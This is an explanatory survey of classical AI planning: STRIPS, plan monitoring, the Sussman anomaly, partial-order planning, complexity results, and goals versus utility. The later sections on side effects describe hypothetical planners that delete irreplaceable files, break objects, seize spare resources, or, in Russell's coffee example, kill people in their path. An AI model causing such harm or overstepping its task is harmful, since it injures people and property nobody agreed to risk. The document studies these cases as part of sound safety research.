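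| Task | Steps in the plan | Total time (seconds) | Time spent on proofs (seconds) | Nodes on the path to the solution | Nodes in the whole search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light | 6 | 113.1 | 83.0 | 13 | 21 |
| Push three boxes together | 4 | 66.0 | 49.6 | 9 | 9 |
| Go to a place in another room | 5 | 123.0 | 104.9 | 11 | 12 |

Nilsson and Fikes attached little importance to the times, because much of the program ran as slow interpreted code. The node counts are more informative. STRIPS explored no unnecessary nodes in the box task and only one in the trip to another room. In all three tasks, every operator it applied during the search ended up in the plan. The search was therefore highly directed, but the tasks were short and had few operators, so the results don't show how STRIPS would have performed with a hundred boxes.

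The plan for the light switch was a strange one:

1. Go to box 1.
2. Climb onto box 1.
3. Climb off box 1.
4. Push box 1 to the light switch.
5. Climb onto box 1.
6. Turn on the light.

Steps 2 and 3 achieve nothing, and the plan would work with only the other four. The operator descriptions suggest why STRIPS included them. To turn on the light, the robot has to be on a box, and the box has to be next to the switch. STRIPS evidently worked on getting the robot onto the box first. But the robot has to be on the floor to push a box, so STRIPS then had it climb down again. Nilsson and Fikes attributed the result to the "depth-first" character of the search, which tends to pursue one line of attack as far as it will go before trying another. They called the solution interesting but not optimal. The plan still met the program's standard for success, since the light was on in the final state.

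The real robot could not climb boxes or operate switches, so the task took place only in the model. It was a version of the monkey and bananas puzzle, which GPS had also solved.

### Numbers in the search but not in the goal

When several nodes awaited further work, STRIPS scored them with a numerical *evaluation function* to choose the next one. The score took account of the number of goals remaining on a node's list, the number and kinds of conditions in those goals, and how complicated the current difference was. In their section on future plans, Nilsson and Fikes also list the cost of the operators applied so far.

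This score only guided the program's search, as scores did in the chess programs of the time. The search ended when the theorem prover proved that the goal held, whatever the score. With a different evaluation function, STRIPS might have found another plan or taken longer, but the same states would have counted as success.

Including operator costs makes STRIPS favor low-cost plans slightly more. But a search that stops at the first plan it finds isn't guaranteed to find the lowest-cost one, as the light switch example shows. Guaranteeing that would require an algorithm such as A*.

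STRIPS counted a goal as met only if its theorem prover could derive the goal from the formulas in the state. The prover stopped after a fixed amount of effort, and STRIPS treated an unfinished proof as a difference even if the goal was in fact true.

### Carrying out the plan

According to Nilsson's report *Shakey the Robot*, SRI worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972. Shakey was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with touch-sensitive feelers, a range finder and a television camera that wobbled when it moved, which gave the robot its name. It had no arms, so it could move objects only by pushing them.

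Green had already seen that no set of axioms would predict the exact result of a push. The box might slip, the floor was uneven, and the robot did not know how the weight in a box was distributed. He proposed that the robot push the box, back away, take a picture, compare the box's position with the intended one and try again. He also saw that a robot that checks its results can use simpler and less accurate axioms.

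Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described PLANEX, a program that did the checking. For each point in the plan, PLANEX worked out the *kernel*, the facts that must hold there for the remaining steps to succeed. It did not compare the real situation after each step with the state STRIPS had predicted, because the two would hardly ever match and most mismatches would not matter.

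Fikes and colleagues arranged these facts in a *triangle table*. Their example is a two-step plan in which the robot goes from room 1 to room 2 and pushes a box back into room 1. In simplified form, the table looks like this:

| Needed for | True from the start | Made true by step 1 | Made true by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: go to room 2 | Robot in room 1; a door joins the rooms | | |
| Step 2: push the box to room 1 | Box in room 2; a door joins the rooms | Robot in room 2 | |
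| Goal: a box in room 1 | The object is a box | | Box in room 1 |

The kernel for a step consists of everything in that step's row and the rows below it, except facts that this step or a later one will supply. Before step 2, for instance, the robot and the box must be in room 2, a door must join the rooms, and the object must be a box. The bottom row is the kernel for the goal.

After each action, PLANEX looked for a kernel that was true, starting with the goal and working backward through the plan. If the goal's kernel was true, the robot stopped. Otherwise, it carried out the step for the latest true kernel. Suppose someone pushes the box into room 1 while the robot is on its way to fetch it. The goal's kernel is now true, so the robot stops. If the robot instead gets stuck in the doorway and remains in room 1, only the kernel for step 1 is true, so it tries the door again. If someone has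 moved the box to a third room with no door to room 1, no kernel is true and STRIPS has to make a new plan.

Fikes worked through a longer case to illustrate what the system should do. The robot has to bring three boxes together, but its model is wrong in several ways. Box 1 is already next to box 2, an unknown box stands in the way, and a door that the model lists as open is closed. The robot heads for where its model places box 1 and bumps into the unknown box. It backs up, takes a picture, adds the obstacle to its model and tries again. When it arrives, box 1 isn't there, so it takes another picture and corrects the model. PLANEX can now establish that boxes 1 and 2 are together, so it skips pushing them. The robot goes to fetch box 3 and finds the door closed. No kernel is true, so PLANEX gives STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal. STRIPS finds a route through two other doors that leads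 to the last step of the old plan, and the robot finishes with that step.

PLANEX could also repair some of STRIPS's own mistakes. Fikes and colleagues mention plans in which one step exactly undoes the step before it, and the light-switch plan is one of these. After step 1, the robot is already on the floor next to box 1, which is all it needs to start pushing. A robot with Shakey's monitor and the ability to climb would have gone straight from step 1 to step 4.

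### Reusing old plans

STRIPS also used the triangle table to reuse old plans. After solving a problem, the program replaced the particular rooms and boxes in the plan with variables wherever the proofs allowed, and stored the result as a new operator, or *macro*. Because the table recorded what each step contributed, STRIPS could take just the useful part of an old plan.

Generalizing a plan could introduce errors. For example, a plan might push one box to one place and a second box to another. Once variables replaced the boxes, both variables could stand for the same box, and the plan would then appear to put that box in two places at once. The original plan was safe because the second push did not delete the result of the first. The program therefore had to add the condition that the result of the first push still holds after the second only if the boxes are different.

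Fikes and colleagues tested macros on five problems in an environment of seven rooms and eight doors, which took about 160 axioms to describe.

| Problem | Time without macros (minutes:seconds) | Time with macros (minutes:seconds) | Steps in the plan without macros | Steps in the plan with macros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3:05 | 3:05 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9:42 | 3:54 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 7:03 | 6:34 | 5 | 5 |
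| 4 | 14:09 | 4:37 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | no solution | 9:13 | – | 11 |

The gains on problems 2 and 4 are large, and STRIPS could not solve problem 5 without macros. But Fikes and colleagues designed the sequence to show the different ways STRIPS could use macros, so each new problem resembled earlier ones. On unrelated problems, more macros would have given the program more operators to consider, often without any benefit.

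Two of the underlying ideas are still in use. One is replacing particular objects with variables. The other is reasoning backward through a plan to find what must be true at each point, which is how PLANEX obtained its kernels. A blog post named after the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes work for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that uses both. According to the post, they let a program learn policies, or general rules for choosing actions, that beat the state of the art in planning.

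### What the designers thought of it later

In their 1993 retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson describe STRIPS as extremely limited in both the planning issues it addressed and the difficulty of the problems it could solve. It allowed only one action at a time and treated every action as instantaneous. They suggest that such severe simplifications may have been necessary to make any early progress on such a hard problem. For many years, most automatic planning research used their framework, and some researchers extended it to worlds that change on their own.

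They also acknowledged weaknesses in the monitor, PLANEX, which continued with an old plan as long as any part of it still applied, on the assumption that making a new one would take a lot of computation. If events had moved the robot closer to the goal by some other route, a new plan might have been shorter, but PLANEX would not search for one. It also treated every sensor reading as correct. If the camera failed to detect a box that was in place, PLANEX had no procedure for checking again before it sent the robot to repeat the work.

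## Why do such planners undo their own work and disturb what the goal leaves out?

A STRIPS operator removes the facts on its delete list even if someone wanted to keep them. If the goal mentions such a fact, the planner must make it true again before the plan can pass the final test, so it repeats its own work. The plan can pass with the fact still missing if the goal doesn't mention it.

### Three blocks

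Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on A. A robot arm can move one block at a time, if the block is *clear*, meaning nothing is on top of it. The arm can put the block on the table or on another clear block. The goal consists of two facts: A is on B, and B is on C.

This problem, the *Sussman anomaly*, is named after Gerald Sussman, who studied it in the early 1970s while working on a program called HACKER. His *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* describes HACKER as a problem solver that improves with practice. The program keeps a library of procedures and writes a new one when none fits. Many planners of the time relied on achieving the parts of a goal one after another, which fails in the Sussman anomaly whichever part comes first.

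If the planner starts with "A on B", C is in the way, so the planner moves C to the table and then A onto B. But B has to be clear before it can go onto C, so A must come off again. If the planner starts with "B on C" instead, a single move is enough, because both blocks are clear. But then A is at the bottom of a stack of three, and the planner has to take the stack apart to reach it.

| Move | Starting with "A on B" | Starting with "B on C" |
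|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C |
| 2 | A onto B | B to the table (undoes move 1) |
| 3 | A to the table (undoes move 2) | C to the table |
| 4 | B onto C | A onto B |
| 5 | A onto B | A to the table (undoes move 4) |
| 6 | – | B onto C |
| 7 | – | A onto B |

Both plans are valid, since both facts are true in the last state. In the course notes *BLOCKS WORLD*, the five-move plan has ten steps, because picking a block up and putting it down count separately. Four of the ten cancel out, which leaves three moves:

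1. Move C to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

Move 1 prepares for "A on B", move 2 achieves "B on C", and move 3 completes "A on B". A planner that finishes one part of the goal before starting on the other can't produce this sequence. Forbidding it to undo finished work doesn't help, because it then gets stuck after achieving whichever part it tries first.

This problem fails Ernst's condition for the success of GPS, because whichever of the two differences the planner removes first, it can't remove the other without bringing the first one back. Adding a third difference, "A is not clear", and ranking it as the hardest, with "B is not on C" next, fixes this. The planner then clears A, puts B on C and puts A on B, and no step undoes an earlier one.

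A planner can also find the right order by working backward from the whole goal. Richard Waldinger's *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously*, which Allen and colleagues reprinted, uses this method, called goal regression. Take a set of facts G and an action a that is supposed to come last. The action is unsuitable if it deletes anything in G. Otherwise, these facts must be true just before it:

R(G, a) = (G \ Add(a)) ∪ Pre(a)

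A planner can work backward from a goal G by finding what must be true before the last action for G to be true after it. This is everything in G except what the action adds, together with the action's precondition. Suppose the goal is to have A on B and B on C, and C starts on top of A. The last move can be A onto B, which requires B to be on C, A to be on the table, and both A and B to be clear. It can't be B onto C, because B would have to be clear while A was on it. Before B is moved onto C, A and B must be on the table and all three blocks must be clear. The initial state meets all of these conditions except that A isn't clear, so the plan begins by moving C to the table.

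### Recording what each step is for

The trouble in the table above comes from fixing the order of the steps too early. In *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, Sacerdoti (1975) pointed out that people carry out plans one step at a time, but a plan need not be a sequence while a program is still building it. His *procedural net* left steps unordered until there was a reason to order them. Programs that do this are called *partial-order planners*. In *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning*, Weld (1994) calls their gradual addition of actions and constraints "refinement".

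*Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* lists four components of an unfinished plan: actions, causal links, ordering constraints, and constraints on what the variables stand for. A *causal link* records that one step supplies a fact that another step needs. A *threat* is a third step that could delete the fact between those two. The planner can remove the threat by ordering that step before the one that supplies the fact or after the one that needs it.

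Dyer, in *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, uses the example of setting a table. Laying the tablecloth requires a clear table, which the start provides. Putting out glasses, plates or silverware means the table is no longer clear, so each of these steps threatens the link between the start and the tablecloth. None of them can happen before the start, so they must all come after the tablecloth. Nothing requires the planner to order these three steps, so the finished plan allows six sequences.

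The same bookkeeping solves the Sussman anomaly. The planner begins with two unordered steps, A onto B and B onto C. B must be clear to move onto C, and moving A onto B would delete that fact, so A must move after B. A must also be clear, so the planner adds a third step, C to the table. That step needs C to be clear, and moving B onto C would delete that fact, so C must move before B. Removing these two threats fixes the order of all three steps.

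STRIPS's triangle table also recorded which step supplied which fact, but STRIPS built the table after finding a plan. A partial-order planner keeps this record during the search, when the planner can still use it to prevent a mistake.

### Why no planner is fast on every problem

Better bookkeeping doesn't make planning easy in general. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a propositional STRIPS problem has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A problem in PSPACE is complete if every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it. A fast method for all STRIPS problems would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Like most computer scientists,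 Bylander assumed that no such method exists, though he noted that nobody had proved it.

With n facts there can be 2ⁿ states, and even the shortest plan may be exponentially long, but a program can establish that a plan exists without storing it, so it needs little memory. To check whether one state can lead to another within N steps, the program picks a possible midpoint and checks whether each half is possible within N/2 steps. It splits the halves in the same way and, if either fails, tries another midpoint. For 100 facts this takes about 100 levels of halving, and the program stores only a few 100-bit states per level, but the running time is astronomical.

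Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by turning computer programs into planning problems. Facts represent the contents of the machine's memory, and each operator simulates one possible step by deleting the old contents and adding the new. A plan exists if and only if the machine accepts.

Deletion is essential to this result. If operators can only add facts, states only grow, and the shortest plan never has more steps than there are facts. If, in addition, no precondition requires a fact to be false, a program can quickly decide whether a plan exists by applying every operator it can until no new facts appear. Finding the *shortest* plan is still hard, even if each operator has one precondition and adds one fact, because a single fact may help with several parts of the goal.

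Bylander also identified some easy cases that allow deletion. Of the cases where he found it easy to decide whether a plan exists, only one seemed easily solvable by means-ends analysis, the one where operators have no preconditions. A slightly modified version of the blocks problem is easy for another reason. A program can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, though the resulting plan may be longer than necessary.

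These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out a program that handles most practical problems well. They apply equally to planners that order steps early and planners that order them late, and they assume a finite list of facts. *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) covers richer versions of planning, some of which are undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case.

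In early 2026, the complexity of planning was still unknown for operators with one precondition and one effect, either of which may be negative. With two preconditions and one effect, planning is PSPACE-complete. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) used a solver to find the longest plan that any problem of a given size in the unresolved case could require. With five facts, which allow 32 states, it has 29 actions. With six facts and 64 states, it has 39, and this calculation took about two weeks on one processor core. These results fit an earlier conjecture that such problems never require exponentially long plans, but two small cases can't settle it.

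### Planning as if nothing were ever deleted

Because deletion causes much of the difficulty, later planners solve an easier version of the problem in which every delete list is empty. Edelkamp and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Hoffmann and Nebel for this *delete relaxation*. The solution may not work in the original problem, but its length is a useful estimate of how far the planner is from the goal.

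In the Sussman anomaly, three first moves are possible:

| First move | Further moves needed if nothing is deleted | Further moves really needed |
|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 2 | 2 |
| C onto B | 3 | 3 |
| B onto C | 3 | 4 |

A planner that picks the move with the lowest estimate makes the right move. One that counts the unmet parts of the goal would put B onto C, because this immediately achieves half of the goal. The relaxed estimate for that move is one too low because, after B has gone back to the table to free C, the relaxed problem treats B as being both on the table and on C, so B never has to return.

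The shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real plan, because a plan that works with deletions also works without them, as long as preconditions only require facts to be true. But Bylander's result means that finding the shortest relaxed plan is itself hard. Planners therefore usually use any relaxed plan they can find quickly, or an estimate of the shortest one's length that takes less computation.

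### Facts that nobody listed

All these methods protect facts that the plan needs or the goal mentions. Suppose the model of the three-room building included a vase in the corridor, and pushing the box past the vase broke it. The four-step plan would still be valid, because the last state only has to satisfy the goal. The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change that the plan causes and the goal doesn't mention.

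Under the STRIPS assumption, which deals with the frame problem, an operator leaves every unmentioned fact as it was. Goals have no such rule, so if a goal doesn't mention a fact, the planner may leave it true or false.

Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to give planners a rule of this kind in *The First Law of Robotics*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of their examples, a construction robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software robot told to bring disk use below 90 percent deletes irreplaceable documents that have no backup.

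Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of constraint to classical planning. The stronger one, *dont-disturb*, protects a condition C throughout the plan. If W₀ is the initial state and Wⱼ is the state after step j of an n-step plan, the constraint says:

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ for every j from 1 to n

For the software robot, C could be that every file is either on a backup tape or still on the disk. Such a constraint forbids only new violations, so if everyone can read a confidential file at the start, the robot doesn't have to protect it. A robot that does nothing creates no new violations and therefore satisfies any set of these constraints, so they can never contradict each other.

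The weaker constraint, *restore*, applies only to the last state. For instance, a robot searching for an old message may decompress some mail files as long as it compresses them again afterward. An order from the user overrides *restore* but not *dont-disturb*. The robot will therefore leave a file decompressed if it can't obey an order otherwise, but it must refuse an order to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting documents that it can't back up.

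To enforce *dont-disturb*, Weld and Etzioni extended the way partial-order planners deal with threats. Before it adds an action, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. Suppose it is considering deleting a file called paper.tex, which has no backup. It has four ways of dealing with a conflict:

- It can ignore the conflict if the effect was already true at the start. This doesn't apply, because the file exists.
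- It can prevent an effect that occurs only under some condition by making the condition false. This doesn't apply either, because deleting a file always removes it.
- It can add a step that makes the effect harmless, such as copying the file to tape.
- It can reject the action and look for another way to free space.

The planner deals with *restore* after finding a plan for the main goal. It adds cleanup goals one by one and drops those it can't achieve. If it has already chosen an action whose mess can't be cleaned up, the mess stays, even if another action would have made none. Reconsidering such choices could mean searching through every way of achieving the main goal. Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they investigated. One reason they gave is that most actions in kitchens and file systems are reversible.

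Weld and Etzioni also considered utility functions, which can express more than their constraints can, including trade-offs. But utility functions turn planning into a search for the best plan, and in the worst case the planner has to examine every plan to find it. They preferred what they called a satisficing approach, which accepts any plan that achieves the goal and respects the constraints. This approach handles resources less well. As they put it, making an omelet means breaking some eggs, and the question is how many. A yes-or-no constraint can forbid or allow breaking eggs, but finding a plan that breaks as few as possible again requires comparing plans.

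Their planner needs a complete description of the initial state and assumes that only its own actions change the world. A person must also specify what to protect. Later work has made planning with such constraints more efficient, but a person still has to state them. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies conditions that must stay false throughout a plan and shows how a planner can learn during the search which states inevitably lead to them.

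### Minimizing the damage

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues looked for methods that work without a list of protected facts. In the simplest one, the planner looks for the plan whose last state differs from the first in the fewest facts, not counting facts the goal mentions.

This count is crude because it includes changes that no plan could avoid and that presumably nobody minds. By this definition, the three-move solution to the Sussman anomaly has seven side effects, including that C is on the table and B is no longer clear, but all seven follow from the goal.

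Klassen and colleagues therefore also defined side effects by their consequences for others. A plan has a *goal side effect* if another agent could reach some goal before the plan but not afterward. In their main example, a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory, leaking oil that keeps animals out of every cell it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it cuts the animals off from all three. But it can clean up to three cells, and if it chooses them well, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain. The raccoon still has to change its planned route, which Klassen and colleagues count separately as a *policy side effect*.

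To find such plans, they rewrite the problem so that an ordinary cost-minimizing planner can solve it. After the truck reaches the factory, the rewritten problem requires a bookkeeping action for each of the animals' goals. The action has zero cost if the animal can still reach the goal and a positive cost if it can't, so the lowest-cost plan blocks the fewest goals. The truck must still reach the factory, so the planner minimizes the damage only among plans that get it there.

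Klassen and colleagues tested this on the truck problem and on adapted versions of standard planning problems. Here are four of the twelve:

| Problem | Goals blocked by an ordinary plan | Goals blocked by the plan with the fewest changed facts | Goals blocked by the plan that protects goals | Planning time, ordinary (seconds) | Planning time, protecting goals (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
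| Wildlife | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 38.0 |
| Floortile-a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 56.4 |
| Floortile-c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 97.2 |
| Storage-c | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 16.2 |

In the wildlife problem, minimizing changes cut the changed facts from 17 to 13 but helped none of the animals. In floortile-a, it cut them from six to two and blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Changing fewer facts is therefore an unreliable way to leave others unharmed. Protecting others' goals worked much better, but planning took at least 40 times as long in these four problems, and the rewriting took additional time.

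Klassen and colleagues supplied the other agents' goals by hand, so their method replaces a list of facts to protect with a list of goals to protect. It also considers only what others can do immediately after the plan, and assumes nobody else acts while the robot carries it out.

### Can the designer just add the missing facts?

In a small model, the designer can fix the goal by adding "the vase is intact". The model for the robot with one box has six facts, and anyone can read through them and decide which ones matter. Designers usually built each model by hand for a particular task, often without the facts needed to represent side effects. According to Klassen and colleagues, this may be why research on classical planning had largely overlooked the problem.

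The suggestion works less well if a program has learned a large model from data. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, describe several reasons people write incomplete goals. They may not think of the vase, or may not know that the model has a fact for it. They may misunderstand a term such as "small", not knowing how small an object must be to count. Someone without training may also assume that the planner knows, as a person would, not to injure anyone. A better-informed or more careful designer could fix all of these problems.

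Two of their other cases are harder to fix. The model may have no fact for the vase, so the designer can't mention it in the goal. Or it may wrongly treat the vase as unbreakable, so a plan can satisfy "the vase is intact" in the model but break the vase in reality. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar regard some incompleteness as inevitable in any model of a complex real-world setting.

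Even with a perfect model, adding facts to the goal protects them only in the last state. A software robot could make a private file public for an hour and then make it private again, which *dont-disturb* would forbid. The designer also can't simply require everything else to stay the same. In the Sussman anomaly, this would require C to stay on A while A is on B and B is on C, which is impossible. Someone has to decide which changes are acceptable. Adding a fact to the goal is a good repair, but only for omissions that someone has noticed.

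### Would a maximizer be more careful?

A maximizing objective that omits the vase doesn't protect it either. If utility is the number of boxes delivered, delivering three boxes has the same utility whether or not the vase breaks. Klassen and colleagues quote Amodei and others, who wrote in 2016 that an objective covering only one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest. Most research on avoiding side effects concerns systems that maximize a reward. For example, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), by Krakovna and colleagues, proposes that such a system should preserve its own ability to carry out later tasks. Klassen and colleagues object that this is not enough if others share the environment. A tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf can still reach it, but shorter agents can't.

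A maximizer can do more damage than a planner with an achievement goal. Suppose the robot can deliver three of five boxes without going near the vase but has to knock it over to reach the other two. If the goal is to have three boxes in the office, the robot does not need to break the vase, although it might if the first plan it finds goes that way. If the goal is to deliver as many boxes as possible, the robot breaks the vase, because doing so brings in two more boxes and the goal doesn't count the vase. It also has reason to take any spare battery or trolley that would help it deliver more.

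An achievement goal does not prevent harm if the easiest way to meet it is harmful. Klassen and colleagues mention an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot told to get coffee kills everyone in its path. Getting coffee is a yes-or-no task, but a planner that also minimizes the number of steps will go through any obstacle that would take extra steps to avoid, unless the obstacle appears in the goal, the constraints or the costs.

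A utility function that includes the vase can specify how many boxes the vase is worth, whereas a goal condition can only require the vase to be intact or leave it out.

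## Is an achievement goal just a utility function with two values?

Formally, an achievement goal is a utility function with two values. If every goal state has a utility of 1 and every other state has 0, a planner that maximizes utility will choose a plan that reaches the goal whenever one exists. The two ideas differ once an instruction involves costs, partial success or a quantity without a limit. Before he co-wrote GPS, Simon had used payoffs of 1 and 0 to argue that people do not maximize.

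### A price that is good enough

Economic theory in the 1950s assumed a person who knows the available options, has a stable ranking of all outcomes and can work out which option leads to the best one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people do such calculations in situations of any complexity. He suggested a simpler payoff with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory.

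One objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will offer more. He also suggested that two values might be a fair approximation if each additional dollar matters less than the one before. In that case the seller does rank prices more finely, and the threshold simplifies that ranking.

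The simplification saves a lot of work. The person looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes and then for an action whose possible outcomes all belong to that set. Once the person has found such an action, more information can't improve the choice, because no outcome scores higher than satisfactory. Simon tried this kind of procedure on two chess positions. There are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player, but he had to examine fewer than 100 of them.

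There may be no satisfactory action, or there may be many. Simon's remedy was to let the threshold, which psychologists call the *aspiration level*, change with experience. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A persistent person may instead keep the same threshold and look for new options.

A maximizer can use a threshold too. In an appendix, Simon worked out the acceptance price that maximizes the seller's expected price for the house. Each day, the seller should refuse any offer below the price they can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must accept the offer on the last day. That offer will be $15,000 on average, so $15,000 is the right threshold for the day before. One day earlier the threshold is $16,250, and a day before that it is about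 $16,950. To a buyer, this seller looks just like one who picked a round number and lowered it as time ran out. So you can't tell from a yes-or-no test alone whether someone derived it by maximizing a quantity.

Simon doubted that real sellers could do the derivation, which requires nearly complete knowledge of the probabilities of future offers. He also thought that people often lack a single quantity to maximize. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige without having any rate of exchange between them. They can still decide whether a job is acceptable by setting a separate threshold for each.

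In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon recalled that leading economists had placed this kind of work, the study of how people actually decide, outside economics. They had offered it full autonomy as long as it did not claim to be closely related to economics.

### When every requirement is a goal

In 1964, Simon applied the idea of several thresholds to organizations. An acceptable decision usually has to meet several requirements, and people call one of them the goal. Simon thought this choice largely arbitrary and preferred to call the whole set the goal. For example, according to TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, theories in this tradition treat profit as a constraint. A firm must earn at least a critical amount, and beyond that its other goals take priority.

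A STRIPS goal has the same form, because every fact in G must be true at the end. If G contains "box in office" and "vase intact", the final test checks both in the same way. They differ only in how they affect the search. The box starts in the storeroom, so the planner looks for operators that will move it. The vase starts intact, so including it in the goal only rules out plans that leave it broken.

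A set of requirements can be impossible to satisfy together. Newell ran into this problem in 1982, when he proposed the *knowledge level*, a way to describe an agent by its knowledge, possible actions and goals without describing its program. An observer who knows these things should be able to predict the agent's behavior from one principle: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

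Newell's principle contains no notion of a best action. If several actions lead to the goal, the agent selects all of them, meaning that an observer can't predict which it will take. If the agent has two goals, Newell keeps only the actions that serve both. A general goal such as saving effort can narrow the choice further. Suppose the robot can reach the office through either of two doors, and one leads past a charging point. If it also has the goal of a full battery, the observer can predict that it will use that door.

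But sometimes no action serves both goals. Newell considered adding preferences between goals and rules for weighing uncertain outcomes, but he concluded that no extension would determine the action in every case. His example was Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?". A princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides the rival her lover would have to marry. She signals to him which door to open, but the story ends without revealing what is behind it. An observer who knew everything she knew and wanted still could not tell whether she sent him to the lady or the tiger.

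A complete utility function would remove the gap by ranking the two outcomes. Newell knew this but thought it defeated the purpose, because such a function states in advance what the agent will choose in every combination of circumstances. He wanted to derive the agent's choices from a few goals and its knowledge of the world. Others have argued that an agent whose goals conflict must act as if it had a utility function, or it will waste its own resources. Newell treated the conflict as a case where the agent's goals don't determine what it will do.

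### One for success, zero for the rest

The formal translation is short. Let s(π) be the state in which plan π ends, starting from a known state and with no uncertainty about what each operator does. For a goal G, define

u(π) = 1 if s(π) contains everything in G, and u(π) = 0 otherwise.

If at least one plan is valid, all valid plans and no others have the highest possible utility, 1. The robot's four-step plan for fetching the box has the same utility as the plan in which it wanders about first. A planner that maximizes utility is therefore just looking for any valid plan. Assigning 1,000 to success and 3 to failure would give the same result, since it only matters that success has the higher number.

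If no valid plan exists, every sequence of operators has a utility of 0, so all of them are optimal for a utility maximizer, including the one that does nothing. STRIPS would instead report failure or run out of time.

The tie between valid plans also depends on actions having certain outcomes. If plans may fail, the plan most likely to succeed has the highest expected utility, even with the same two values.

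In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) call the two-valued case "simple goal satisfaction". They reviewed the papers from three planning conferences between 1992 and 1996. Of the 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and clearly defined success, 55 used this definition. Most planning research of the period treated any two plans that reached the goal as equally good.

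The translation preserves the ranking of plans but can lose the way the goal is written down, which means-ends analysis depends on. A goal condition is a formula, and a planner can compare its parts with the operators' add lists to see which actions might help. This is how STRIPS found its differences. A planner given only the number u(π) can detect that a plan has failed but not what is missing, because every failure scores 0, whether the box is one door away from the office or still in the storeroom. Haddawy and Hanks point out that with an arbitrary preference of this sort, a planner has to build complete plans and compare them, with no guidance on how to repair a bad one.

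### Costs, deadlines and partial success

Valid plans no longer all tie once actions reduce utility. Suppose that getting the box into the office is worth 1 and each step subtracts 0.01. The four-step plan is then worth 0.96 and a sixteen-step plan 0.84, so the shorter plan is better. If each step subtracts 0.3, even the four-step plan is worth −0.2, so the best plan is to leave the box where it is, which is worth 0.

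A planner that must reach its goal at the lowest cost will use the lowest-cost plan that reaches it, however high that cost is. If a planner instead weighs the goal against the cost of reaching it, it will abandon the goal when the cost is too high. Both planners have a goal and a cost function, but the goal is an achievement goal in the full sense only for the planner that must reach it.

Haddawy and Hanks wanted to express instructions that simple goal satisfaction can't capture, such as "bring me these three books from the library, but if one is out, bring the other two anyway". They gave each goal its own utility function and combined them, in the simplest version, as a weighted sum:

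U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + kₙUₙ + kᵣUᵣ

Each U from 1 to n measures how far the plan satisfies one goal, and Uᵣ measures how well it conserves resources such as fuel and money. The weights determine how much the planner should give up on one term to gain on another. Adding these terms is valid only if the value of one goal doesn't depend on whether the plan achieves the others. A truck that is fueled but not loaded may be useless, so "fueled and loaded by 7 a.m." has to count as a single goal.

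A single goal can be partly achieved. Someone who wants block B on top of a red block might assign 1 to that outcome, 0.7 to B on a block of another color, and 0 to B not being on any block. Deadlines can be gradual too. In one example, a truck has to deliver tomatoes within 240 minutes. A delivery on time has its full value, one that is a minute late loses a fortieth of that value, and one more than 40 minutes late is worth nothing.

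These additions change the search as well as the ranking. PYRRHUS, a planner that Hanks built with Williamson, had to keep searching after it found a plan that reached the goal, because another might finish earlier or use fewer resources. To avoid examining every plan, it calculated the highest value an unfinished plan could have once completed, and dropped that plan if it had already found one worth more. On 13 delivery problems, rules of thumb written for ordinary goals usually helped even more in finding the best plan than in finding any plan, because they led quickly to a good plan that PYRRHUS could use to reject many others.

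Finding the best plan was easier than finding a valid one when the deadline was so early that every plan missed it, but harder when the deadline was late enough for any sensible plan to meet it. A likely reason is that PYRRHUS can use differences in lateness to discard bad plans early in the search, and the later deadline removes those differences.

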